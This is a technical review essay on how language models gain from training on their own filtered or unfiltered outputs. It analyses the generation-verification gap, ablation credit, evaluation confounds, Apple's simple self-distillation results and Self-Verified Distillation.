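# Where the gains come from when a model trains on its own outputs and beats its teacher

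## How a student can beat its teacher, and how the gain is divided

Self-training is a way to improve a machine-learning model using its own outputs. A language model answers many questions, a check filters out the bad answers, and the model trains on the rest. It often ends up more accurate than it was when it wrote the answers. This looks odd at first, because the weaker version wrote every answer in the training set.

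The recipe goes back at least to STaR (2022), which kept a model's written-out reasoning whenever it ended in the right answer. A survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), calls the family "generate-then-filter" and lists other filters: a set of safety principles, a majority vote among several answers, or the model's own evaluation. If a model can produce training data for a better model, AI systems might speed up the wider research loop, in which they help design models, data and training methods. How far that can go depends on whether the gain comes from selecting answers, choosing questions, or the training step itself.

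### One round of the loop

A training round begins with a question pool, the set of questions or prompts used in that round. The model that answers them is called the teacher. At each step, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random, so eight attempts at the same question usually give eight different answers. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding. At one, it draws tokens using the model's unchanged probabilities.

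A verifier then filters the answers. It can be a program that runs code against tests, a proof checker, a reward model (a second network trained to score answers), or the teacher itself, prompted to grade its own work. Finally, supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the kept answers more probable, and the resulting model is the student. In self-distillation, the student starts as a copy of the teacher or of the base model the teacher came from. Repeating the process for several rounds makes a self-training loop.

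Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, ran such a round on a model with 14 billion parameters that writes small video games. The model wrote eight games for each of 111 briefs, 888 in all. A game engine tried to launch every one, and 73 started without an error. The researchers added 67 working games to the reference games in the training set and retrained the model. On 25 briefs for kinds of game the model had never trained on, the share of attempts that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 13.6%.

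The teacher wrote all 67 of those games, but it also wrote more than 800 broken ones. When researchers report that a student beats its teacher, they usually compare the student, which trained on answers that had passed a check, with the teacher's first sampled answer, which had not been checked.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) shows how much better selected draws can be. The researchers trained a small network to compute the eigenvalues of matrices. With a tolerance of 1%, its single greedy answer was right 20.2% of the time, while at least one of 50 candidate answers to the same problem was right 60.4% of the time. (A figure of this kind is usually called pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct; pass@1 is single-attempt accuracy.) But when the researchers used the network's own probabilities to choose among the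 50, accuracy was 19.2%, no better than the greedy answer, because those probabilities didn't identify which candidates were correct.

A user with a good verifier could skip the training and take the best of 50 answers every time, but this means generating 50 answers to each question. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes self-training as a way to do this extra computation once, during training, so that the student gives in one attempt what the teacher reached only by search. A student can therefore beat the teacher's first answer and still do worse than the teacher and verifier together.

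### The size of the prize

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, put this into a formula. Write J(f) for the average score of model f over the questions and over its random answers. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, J(f) is just pass@1. A verifier g gives each answer an estimated score u_g, and a weight function w turns that estimate into a weight. In plain filtering the weight is 1 if the estimate reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Now take the teacher's probabilities for each question, multiply every answer's probability by its weight, and rescale so that they again add up to one. The result is the reweighted distribution, f[w(u_g)]. It describes an imaginary model that behaves like the teacher but gives only answers that pass. The generation-verification gap is the difference in score between the two:

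gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u_g)]) − J(f)

Training tries to turn the imaginary model into a real one and never quite manages it. Call the student f′, and let ε be the most by which its score can differ from that of the reweighted distribution. Then

J(f′) − J(f) ≥ gap(f, g) − ε

This follows because the student's gain equals the gap plus whatever the training step adds, or minus whatever it loses, and it loses at most ε.

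Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, because a model already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. For each question, they divide the improvement by the largest possible improvement, which is the best possible score minus the teacher's average score. They then average the results over all questions.

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on every question in the pool, and a verifier passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier passes 36 of the 40 right ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones, so 36 of the 54 kept answers, or 66.7%, are right. The gap is 26.7 points, and the relative gap is 0.44. If the training step loses at most 5 points, the student will score at least 61.7%.

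The odds that a kept answer is right equal the original odds times the ratio of the verifier's pass rate for right answers to its pass rate for wrong ones. Here that is 40:60 times 3, or 2:1. A verifier that passes right and wrong answers equally often leaves the odds unchanged, however strict it is. Halving the pass rate for wrong answers, from 30% to 15%, raises the share of kept answers that are right from 67% to 80%. Raising the pass rate for right answers from 90% to 100% instead raises that share only to 69%.

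If questions are not equally hard, the accuracy of the kept answers can overstate the gain from selection. Suppose half the questions in the pool are easy, with 70% right answers, and half are hard, with 10%. With the same verifier, 66.7% of the kept answers are still right, but two thirds of them now come from easy questions. Accuracy rises from 70% to 87.5% on easy questions and from 10% to 25% on hard ones. The average rises from 40% to 56.3%, so the gap as Song and colleagues define it is only about 16 points. The rest of the apparent 26.7-point improvement comes from an unintended shift toward easy questions. Separating the effect of selection from the effect of this shift requires holding the number of kept answers per question fixed.

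### Three conditions, and how they fail

Song and colleagues list what a round needs before it can help: varied outputs, an informative verifier, and a faithful update.

Selection can help only if the teacher's answers to the same question vary. A teacher that decodes greedily gives the same answer every time, so the gap is zero however good the verifier is.

An informative verifier is harder to find, particularly when the model checks itself. Song and colleagues found gaps below one point on trivia questions, presumably because a model that lacks a fact can't check it either. The problem also doesn't go away on its own as models improve. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports experiments in which models got better at producing answers without getting correspondingly better at checking them.

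Feng and colleagues work out exactly how bad a verifier can be and still help, in an idealised case with two possible labels, a simple classifier and unlimited data. If the verifier passes right labels at rate φ and wrong ones at rate ψ, the student becomes perfect when the teacher's error rate is below 1/(1 + ψ/φ) and gets every label wrong when it is above. Below this threshold, most of the labels the verifier keeps are right. With the pass rates of the invented example, the threshold is 75%, so a teacher that errs 60% of the time produces a perfect student. Without a filter, the threshold drops to 50%, and the same teacher produces a student that is always wrong.

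The effect in real training has been less dramatic. Zhou and colleagues fixed the number of kept answers to programming problems at 1,300 and varied only the share that were right. The student gained 7.39 points when all of them were right, 3.59 when half were, and 1.89 when a quarter were. The relationship is almost linear, which implies a gain of about 4.9 points at the two-thirds share in the invented example. Including wrong answers did much more harm than leaving out right ones. Replacing a quarter of the right answers with wrong ones reduced the gain by 1.58 points. Hiding three quarters of the right answers from the training set, when enough remained to fill the quota, reduced it by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

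Some wrong answers do more harm than others, though. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed one round of training on filtered data for a linear regression and split the student's error in two. One part is random noise, which shrinks as the filtered data grow. The other part comes from the verifier's bias and the first model's error, and more data does not remove it. The 18 wrong answers in the invented example may be unrelated slips, or they may all be the same mistake, one the verifier consistently misses, in which case the student will learn it.

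The assumption of a faithful update deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. The loss in the training step was large in the programming experiment, although Song and colleagues write that it is often small. Training only on correct answers raised the model's score on new problems from 20.4% to about 28%, whereas a hypothetical model that gave only correct answers would score 100% on every problem it could answer at all. One likely reason is the size of the change required. A model grading itself shifts its own distribution slightly, and fine-tuning can copy a slight shift, but a strict external test requires a far larger change than 1,300 examples can teach. The bound still holds in such a case, but it guarantees almost nothing. The gap is better read as a measure of the gain available from selection than as a forecast of how much the student will improve.

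### Dividing the credit

Most published recipes change several things at once. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) complain in *What to Practice and What to Trust* that recent pipelines for training image generators choose new prompts and filter the images at the same time, often with a new training objective and budget as well, so the value of each choice is unknown. Researchers can measure each one through ablation, which means training again with one ingredient removed and everything else unchanged, then comparing the results.

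It sounds like subtraction, but the answer depends on the order. Take four students with invented scores:

| | Ordinary questions | Diverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| First draws | 50 | 52 |
| Filtered answers | 56 | 62 |

Adding the filter first gains 6 points, and then adding the diverse questions gains another 6. In the reverse order, the questions add 2 points and the filter adds 10. Both ways of dividing the 12-point gain are correct. Such numbers could plausibly arise because the diverse questions are harder, so the teacher's first answers to them are often wrong and help little until a filter removes the errors.

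Testing each ingredient alone gives 6 and 2, a total of 8 for a recipe that gained 12. Removing each ingredient from the full recipe gives 10 and 6, a total of 16. Authors who report only one of these tables can make the same ingredient look minor or decisive without a single false number. (*UniSD* (2026), a self-distillation recipe with five components, comes with both.)

Economists and bank risk modellers know this problem. *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) recommends using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each ingredient's contribution over every possible order of adding the ingredients. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies the same idea to bank forecasts. Applied to the student's gain, the method gives the filter 8 points and the questions 4, which add up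 to the full 12. It requires more training runs, since two ingredients need four students, three need eight and five need thirty-two.

The average is a convention for dividing credit, and it can mislead a team deciding what to change. A team that already filters its answers and is considering better questions should expect them to add 6 points. Zhou and colleagues also found that the value of more sampling depends on the filter. Sampling four times as many answers per problem added 1.62 points with a strict filter and nothing measurable with a lax one.

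The division of the gain also depends on the starting point. In the invented table, the 50 is the result for a student trained on first draws from ordinary questions. If the untrained model's result were used instead, any effect of the training step itself would be credited to the filter. Research on the much larger first stage of training has a similar problem. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the measured rate of progress can look unbounded against one reference model and nonexistent against another.

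### What else moves the score

Even a clean ablation can credit selection or questions with a gain that came from somewhere else.

Answer format is the most common source of gains that don't reflect better reasoning. In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), a base model with 4 billion parameters scored 0 out of 200, although spot checks showed sound reasoning and correct answers. The model did not reliably finish with the line that the scoring program looked for, so fine-tuning on almost any well-formatted text would have raised its score. Using two scoring programs, one strict about format and one tolerant, can separate formatting gains from reasoning gains. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the share of responses with correct reasoning but the wrong format fell in one case from 38.8% to 0.6%, so 38.2 points must be subtracted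 from the improvement before any of it can count as better reasoning. In Song and colleagues' work, two students scored higher after one round than the filtered answers they had trained on, because they followed the required format more closely.

Fine-tuning can also make answers longer or shorter, which can change a score without any change in ability, for instance when a token limit cuts off a long answer before its conclusion. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format and length of mathematical answers came close to the results of rewarding correct answers. This training method differs from filtering and fine-tuning, but the result shows how much format and length can raise a benchmark score.

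The extra training steps might also improve a student, whatever the data. Few recipes include a control for this, but Zhou and colleagues ran one by replacing the 67 self-written games with 67 exact copies of reference games. The clean-launch rate fell to 5.6%, from 8.8% for the starting model, so extra training does not explain their gain.

Decoding settings can affect a model's score more than anything else does. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models on three mathematics benchmarks and found that temperature alone changed accuracy by up to 15%. The random seed mattered about as much on small tests. One of the benchmarks has only 30 questions, so a single lucky answer adds about three percentage points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models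 and concluded that most had understated the starting model's score. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did under proper settings. Verma's practitioner's handbook, *What Broke & Why* (2026), lists sample size, decoding and answer extraction as the first things to check when a result does not reproduce.

With enough independent sources, a student can outperform them through low-temperature decoding alone, without any filter. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on statements from 100 simulated experts, each right about only 20% of the facts and wrong in its own way. Under greedy decoding the model answered more than 80% of queries correctly, because the experts' errors were scattered and the correct answer was the most common one. At temperature one it stayed near 20%. A single teacher whose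 errors scatter in this way can get the same benefit by decoding greedily. So a student at temperature zero may beat a teacher at temperature one without learning anything new, and the comparison is fair only if both use the same settings or each uses its own best ones.

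## Training on unfiltered outputs: Apple's code-generation experiment

The most direct way to measure the training step is to remove the verifier. When every answer goes into the training set, right or wrong, the generation-verification gap is zero, and selecting answers can't explain a gain. Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple ran this experiment on programming problems in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026), and all six of their models improved.

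### The recipe and the scores

The researchers took 10,168 competitive-programming problems and had a model write one solution to each. They threw out empty answers and one-line stubs, but did not run the code or compare it with reference solutions. Then they fine-tuned the same model on the remaining solutions. They call this simple self-distillation, or SSD.

The sampling is unusual. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the model that gained most, Apple raised the temperature to 1.6, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, and then truncated the distribution to remove its tail. Top-k truncation keeps only the k most likely tokens (here 20). Top-p truncation keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (here 0.8). The software then samples from the remaining tokens. SSD therefore selects tokens by their probability, but it doesn't filter answers by whether they work.

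The main test was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems from February to May 2025. In the table, "thinking" models write out long reasoning before they answer, and "instruct" models don't.

| Model | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@5 before | pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 56.8 |
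| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 | 67.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 88.0 |

Much of the improvement came on hard problems, where Qwen3-30B-Instruct went from 18.3% to 33.6% at pass@1 and from 31.1% to 54.1% at pass@5. Pass@5 rose by more than pass@1 in all four Qwen models, whereas it would have risen by less if training had only made the models repeat their most likely answers.

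That doesn't show that the student can solve problems the original model couldn't, since five draws are very few. *Phantom Gains* (2026) used a baseline of 1,408 draws from an untrained model. Self-training with a filter significantly raised the solve rate on at most two of the problems the model had rarely or never solved, while training on an external teacher's answers did so on eight to eleven. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe their gains as latent capability that the usual decoding settings leave unused.

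With 131 problems, a gain of 12.9 points amounts to about 17 problems. Results on the older LiveCodeBench v5, which has 374 problems, support the main result. Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 45.8% to 54.3% there, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 34.3% to 45.7%. Llama and Qwen3-30B-Thinking gained only 0.8 points each, which may be noise. The GPT-OSS-20B row must contain an error. It lists an overall pass@1 gain of 5.3 points, but changes of +3.3 on easy problems, −0.8 on medium ones and +1.7 on hard ones, and the overall gain can't be larger than the largest of these. The scores by difficulty imply an overall gain of between one and two points.

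The thinking models' smaller gains are also hard to interpret, because they trained for 300 steps and the instruct models for 2,500.

### Could better decoding do the same?

The scores before and after training come from different decoding settings. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the temperature was 0.7 before training and 0.9 after. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the original model across a range of temperatures. Its pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%, so the trained model beat the original's best score by 11.8 points. The margin was 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 2.2 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 1.1 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

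This comparison still slightly favours SSD, because the researchers could tune its training temperature and truncation as well as the evaluation settings, and the paper names no separate set of problems for choosing these settings. Lucky tuning could plausibly produce a margin of 1.1 points, but not one of 11.8.

A second set of runs, with fewer training steps, separated the effects of temperature and truncation. Without truncation, results depended mostly on the product of the training and evaluation temperatures, with the best scores near a product of 1.2. Training on samples drawn at a high temperature and evaluating at a low one worked about as well as the reverse. The best run with truncation scored 49.7%, higher than any run without it in that set.

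### Locks and forks

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, such as the value that must follow `if n ==`. At a "fork", several tokens would work and lead to different solutions. For example, a function might begin with a loop, a recursive call or a new data structure.

The model needs precision at locks because small risks add up. If each of 1,000 tokens carries a 0.1% risk of a fatal error, about 37% of programs avoid one. At a risk of 0.01%, about 90% do. The model needs variety at forks because its most likely approach may be wrong for the problem. Lowering the temperature reduces errors at locks but also reduces variety at forks, and raising it increases both. The researchers call this the precision-exploration conflict.

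An invented example shows how truncated sampling eases it. At the lock, the correct token has a probability of 80% and 20 useless tokens have 1% each. At the fork, three workable tokens have 40%, 20% and 20%, and 20 useless tokens again have 1% each. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the training samples come from temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.8. At the lock, the correct token reaches 80% alone, so all the others drop out. At the fork, the three workable tokens reach 80% together, and after rescaling they have 50%, 25% and 25%. A student that learned these probabilities perfectly would compare with the original model as follows, with no truncation at evaluation:

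| | Original, temp. 0.5 | Original, temp. 1 | Original, temp. 2 | Student, temp. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock: correct token | 99.7% | 80% | 31% | 100% |
| Fork: favourite token | 66% | 40% | 18% | 41% |
| Fork: each of the other two | 17% | 20% | 13% | 29% |
| Fork: all useless tokens | 1% | 20% | 57% | 0% |

No temperature works well for the original model at both positions. At 0.5 it is safe at the lock but takes the most likely branch two times in three, and at 2 it is useless at both. The student can run at temperature 2 without risk because training has removed the tail of unlikely tokens that a high temperature would otherwise boost. Top-p doesn't fix the original model at temperature 2, because decoding software normally applies temperature first. At the lock, 15 useless tokens then pass the top-p cutoff, and the correct token gets only 37% of the probability.

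Measurements on Qwen3-30B-Instruct are consistent with this explanation. After SSD, the model's top few tokens held more of the total probability. Raising the temperature also left more tokens available to sample after truncation than it did in the original model.

### The theory, and a gap in it

The account also has a mathematical form. At a given position, let T be the training temperature, S the set of tokens that survive truncation, and K the total probability that the student gives to S. Apart from a constant, the training loss is

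loss = −log K + (1 − T) · H + T · D

Here H, a Rényi entropy of order 1/T, measures how evenly the student spreads its probability within S. D is the distance between the sampling distribution and the student's own probabilities within S, taken at temperature T. Lowering the first term moves probability from the tail to the tokens in S. When T is above 1, the factor (1 − T) is negative, so training also spreads probability more evenly within S. The last term keeps the student close to the teacher's relative probabilities. All three terms matter at a fork, but at a lock S may hold a single token, and then only the first term matters because there is nothing to even out.

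At temperature 1 with no truncation, the first two terms vanish. The third starts at its minimum because the student begins as a copy of the teacher. The expected update is therefore zero, so by this theory, plain retraining on a model's own samples should only add noise.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that decoding alone can't match SSD, because one temperature and one truncation rule must work for both locks and forks. This is true of a single pass. But a student that fit its training target perfectly would just be the original model with the training-time sampling rule built in. Software could produce the same result without any training by applying that rule to the original model at every token, rescaling the probabilities, and then applying the evaluation settings as a second pass. The researchers do consider truncating first and adjusting the temperature afterwards, but object that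 the original model's probabilities would still determine which tokens survive. However, the student's training target also comes from those probabilities.

Their simulation has the same problem. It uses a 16-token vocabulary, and a successful path must get through one fork and three locks. At their best temperatures, the original model succeeds 8.3% of the time (at 0.64) and the student 13.8% (at 2.09). The simulated student's probabilities are exactly those of the truncated distribution, so two-pass decoding of the simulated original would also reach 13.8%. The temperature sweep on the real models didn't include two-pass decoding, which is the control most worth adding. If two-pass decoding closed the gap between the original model and the student, SSD would be a convenient way to store a better decoding rule in the weights.

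Earlier work on self-distillation explained gains without a verifier differently. In *Born Again Neural Networks* (2018), students outperformed the teachers whose outputs they learned from, despite having the same architecture and starting from new random weights. *Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond* (2019) notes that these students also trained on the task itself, and credits the gain to internal representations that grow richer with each generation. In *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (2020), Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett analysed an idealised case and found that each round reduces the number of basis functions the student can use to build a solution. A few rounds therefore reduce overfitting, but further rounds make the student too simple. The practical benefit was modest. According to the review *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher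 Learning for Visual Intelligence* (2020), combining all the generations works better than a single network, but not better than combining the same number of networks trained separately from scratch. In SSD, by contrast, the student keeps its teacher's weights and never sees a true label, though it too learns a pruned version of its teacher.

### Training on gibberish

If SSD works by reshaping probabilities, the training programs shouldn't need to be good. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training on outputs sampled from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at temperature 2 with no truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code. One sample opens with a dozen lines of coherent Python and then turns into fragments of several languages. The student trained on these outputs scored 48.1% at pass@1, which is 5.7 points above the original model, and 64.0% at pass@5, which is 10.5 points above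 it.

Those figures are the best of 100 combinations of checkpoint and evaluation temperature, all scored on the same 131 problems, so they somewhat overstate the method's benefit. But several neighbouring combinations came within a point or two, and 62 of the 100 beat the original model. Correct code seems unlikely to explain the gains.

But the result is also hard to explain with the theory. If the training outputs are sampled without truncation, a perfectly fitted student decoded at temperature 0.9 is identical to the original model decoded at 1.8 with the same evaluation-time truncation. Unless the original does unexpectedly well at 1.8, something else produced most of the 5.7-point gain. The fit may have been imperfect in a helpful way, or the student may have learned something from the problems and the layout of the answers.

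Zhou and colleagues' work suggests the opposite. They found a near-linear relationship between correct answers in the training set and gain, and extending it to a set with no correct answers gives a gain of about zero. Evidently, the training step doesn't add a fixed gain regardless of the model and sampling settings.

### Practice, and attempts by others

The training problems and the main test problems are both competitive programming, so practice could explain part of the gain. But Apple's training problems came from a separate collection, which avoids a flaw that *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found in a method whose teacher sees a correct solution. That method's gains on LiveCodeBench v6 vanished on problems outside the training set.

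Outside competitive programming, the gains mostly disappeared. The two 30-billion-parameter models stayed within about two points of their old scores on tests of mathematics, general programming, code understanding and general knowledge. On HumanEval, a test of general programming, the five models' Python scores changed by −0.6 to +1.9 points. The larger models were already near 95%, but Llama started at 65.2% and gained only 1.9 points, less than one would expect if SSD cleaned up locks in code generally. The one clear exception was Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which gained about ten points on a test of predicting what code does.

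Smaller models also scored worse on some tests. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, and from 47.5% to 31.7% on shell scripts. Llama fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on the same AIME because it often answered with a block of code instead of a number. This is direct evidence that the training taught a formatting habit, whatever else it taught. The same habit could easily raise programming scores, and the paper doesn't report how often the grader failed to find code in the answers before and after training.

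Running the recipe on questions from an unrelated field would separate the effect of practice from that of reshaping. Looking closely at training at temperature 1 without truncation would too, because the theory predicts no gain there and any improvement would point to practice or noise. The researchers ran this setting but discussed it only as part of an overall curve.

Other groups have had less success, although none has replicated the experiment exactly. Hao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection*, used an adapted SSD as a baseline for their own method, with different training questions and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. On MBPP, a test of short Python programs, it raised the scores of two models and lowered those of three. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 28.4% to 31.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct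 from 58.5% to 57.1%. On school mathematics, the same Qwen model fell from 49% to 28%. In *UniSD*, an SSD baseline scored at or slightly below the untrained model on multiple-choice science questions, even those in its training set. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, found that unfiltered outputs made Qwen3-4B worse on LiveCodeBench itself, though they sampled at temperature 0.8 with a looser top-p of 0.95. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, adapted a baseline for software agents but used temperature 1 and no truncation, so their result can't test Apple's explanation.

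Hao and colleagues also tried retraining on raw outputs. This raised Llama's MBPP score from 28.4% to 38.0%, well above what SSD achieved, but cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 58.5% to 38.7%. Both changes are far from the average effect of zero that theory predicts for unmodified samples. Apple's 12.9-point gain is therefore best read as the combined effect of retraining on contest problems with well-chosen sampling settings. The share due to reshaping is unknown until someone repeats Apple's recipe with controls for format and practice.

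## When the model checks its own answers: Self-Verified Distillation

Many subjects have no program that can test an answer, so Lee and Liang used the teacher itself as the verifier in a method they call Self-Verified Distillation. The model starts from questions without answers and gets no outside information about which of its solutions are right.

### Three checks, repeated

The questions came from OpenThoughts, a public training collection: 53,125 in mathematics, 26,041 in science and 9,168 in programming. The model writes n solutions to each question, then checks every solution in three ways. In the cycle consistency check, the model sees only the solution and guesses the question. It then compares its guess with the real question in a second prompt, which should catch solutions to a different problem. In the factuality check, the model looks for wrong facts, arithmetic or logic, and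 is told to lean towards accepting when unsure. In the stricter correctness check, it works out its own reference solution and accepts only a complete answer that is at least 95% correct.

Each check runs v times, and a single rejection discards the solution. The first passing solution to each question goes into the training set, and questions with no passing solution are dropped. The model then fine-tunes on this set.

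Strict checking needs many samples because it also rejects right answers. Suppose a right solution passes any one judgement 97% of the time, a wrong one passes 85% of the time, and the judgements are independent. With v = 1, 91% of right solutions and 61% of wrong ones pass all three checks. With v = 5 there are 15 judgements, and the pass rates fall to 63% and 9%. A much larger share of the kept solutions is right, but hard questions are more likely to drop out. If the model gets a question right one time in ten, only 14% of its solutions pass, so with n = 1 the question usually drops out. With n = 8, at least one solution passes 71% of the time.

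Real judgements by one model aren't independent. If the model reliably misses an error, that error will pass all 15 checks, so repetition removes random mistakes but not blind spots. Outside judges have blind spots too. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found that a judge's doubts about one kind of question can spread to new questions of that kind.

### What the filter added

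Lee and Liang tried ten versions of the recipe on Qwen3-4B. The mathematics tests were two contests, AIME 2026 and the February 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT). The science tests were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice questions) and Humanity's Last Exam. The programming tests were versions 5 and 6 of LiveCodeBench. The table gives the gain over the original model in percentage points, averaged over the two tests in each subject.

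| Training data | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | +2.4 | +3.3 | −1.6 |
| n = 1, v = 1 | +3.2 | +3.7 | +1.6 |
| n = 1, v = 3 | +3.6 | +3.8 | +4.1 |
| n = 1, v = 5 | +1.5 | +2.6 | +4.0 |
| n = 4, v = 1 | +3.2 | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| n = 4, v = 3 | +4.4 | +6.6 | +1.0 |
| n = 4, v = 5 | +3.7 | +2.9 | +2.3 |
| n = 8, v = 1 | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.4 |
| n = 8, v = 3 | +4.1 | +2.8 | +3.6 |
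| n = 8, v = 5 | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |

The 16.7-point gain in mathematics given in the abstract is the sum of the gains on AIME (10.0) and HMMT (6.7). The average gain is 8.4 points. The abstract's figures for science and programming are also sums.

The first row shows the gain without any checking. The filter and the extra samples together add the difference between the first and last rows, which is 6.0 points in mathematics, 2.3 in science and 5.8 in programming. Some of that difference may come from a change in the question pool, since the filter also removes questions for which no answer passed.

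The mathematics results fit the argument about strict checking. Raising v from 3 to 5 cut the gain when n was 1 and doubled it when n was 8. But the doubling comes almost entirely from AIME, where the score rose from 61.0% to 69.3%. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the rise equals two and a half problems, though averaging over ten runs removes some of the luck in sampling. On the four mathematics benchmarks that Lee and Liang used to choose checkpoints, the best filtered model gained 5.0 points on average and the unfiltered one gained 3.8, so the filter added about one point there instead of six.

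The programming results don't fit the argument. One sample with v = 3 did about as well as eight samples with v = 5, using roughly a thirteenth as many model calls. With v = 1, going from one sample to four turned a gain into a loss. A weak filter may let in bad answers to hard questions when given more samples, but random variation between training runs, which can amount to a few points, is at least as likely an explanation.

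Lee and Liang also replaced the three checks with a single prompt asking whether the answer was correct. With n = 8 and v = 5, the average gain in mathematics was 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for the full set of checks. They conclude that the structure of the checks matters. However, at v = 5 the simple prompt uses five calls per solution and the full set uses twenty, because cycle consistency takes two calls. A fair comparison would repeat the simple prompt until it was as strict as the full set. The gain also fell to 4.9 points when they trained on every accepted solution instead of only the first, because keeping them all tilts the training set towards easy questions.

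The recipe with n = 8 and v = 5 helped two other model sizes too:

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +3.2 | +4.4 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.6 | +2.7 | +5.0 |

Some of these gains probably don't come from better reasoning. The smallest model went from 16.7% to 26.4% on GPQA Diamond. The questions have four options, so it rose from below chance to about chance, probably because training fixed its answer format. The 8B model's gain on LiveCodeBench v5, from 38.6% to 42.8%, also looks odd, because the smaller 4B model scored 45.1% before training. Something other than programming ability was probably holding down the 8B model's score, and training may have partly fixed that.

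### Checking once or checking every time

Lee and Liang also had the original model apply the same checks to its solutions for each new question and return one that passed. The trained model makes one call per question, while this method takes up to 168: 8 to generate solutions, plus 4 checking calls repeated 5 times for each solution.

| Model | Test | Original, 1 call | Checked at answer time, up to 168 calls | Trained, 1 call |
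|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | AIME 2026 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| 0.6B | HMMT | 6.7 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| 4B | AIME 2026 | 59.3 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| 4B | HMMT | 39.3 | 45.3 | 46.0 |
| 8B | AIME 2026 | 62.0 | 67.7 | 64.7 |
| 8B | HMMT | 42.3 | 47.0 | 48.7 |

The trained model won five of the six comparisons, though never by more than two points. I would call that a tie in accuracy and a large saving in cost. (Building the mathematics training set took up to 8.9 million calls, so it pays for itself after about 53,000 questions, leaving aside the cost of fine-tuning.)

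A tie is better than expected, since training usually loses part of the filter's benefit. One likely reason is that fine-tuning also helped in other ways. In mathematics, training on even unfiltered answers raised the 4B model's score by 2.4 points, a gain that checking at answer time can't provide.

### The conflict over unfiltered code

Unfiltered code helped every model in Apple's experiment but hurt Qwen3-4B in Lee and Liang's, including on the older LiveCodeBench version they used for choosing checkpoints. The set-ups differ in almost every respect:

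| | Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Lee and Liang, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | 2507 release | 2507 release | original release |
| Programming questions | 10,168 | 10,168 | 9,168 |
| Sampling temperature | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Top-p | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000005 | 0.00002 |
| Answers processed in training, with repeats | 80,000 | 9,600 | up to 256,000 |
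| Change on LiveCodeBench v5 | +11.4 | +3.5 | −2.1 |
| Change on LiveCodeBench v6 | +7.5 | +3.3 | −1.1 |

The thinking model is the closer comparison, since Lee and Liang's model also wrote out long reasoning before answering. This comparison reduces the conflict to about five points, some of which could be noise. The two teams also used test problems from slightly different date ranges.

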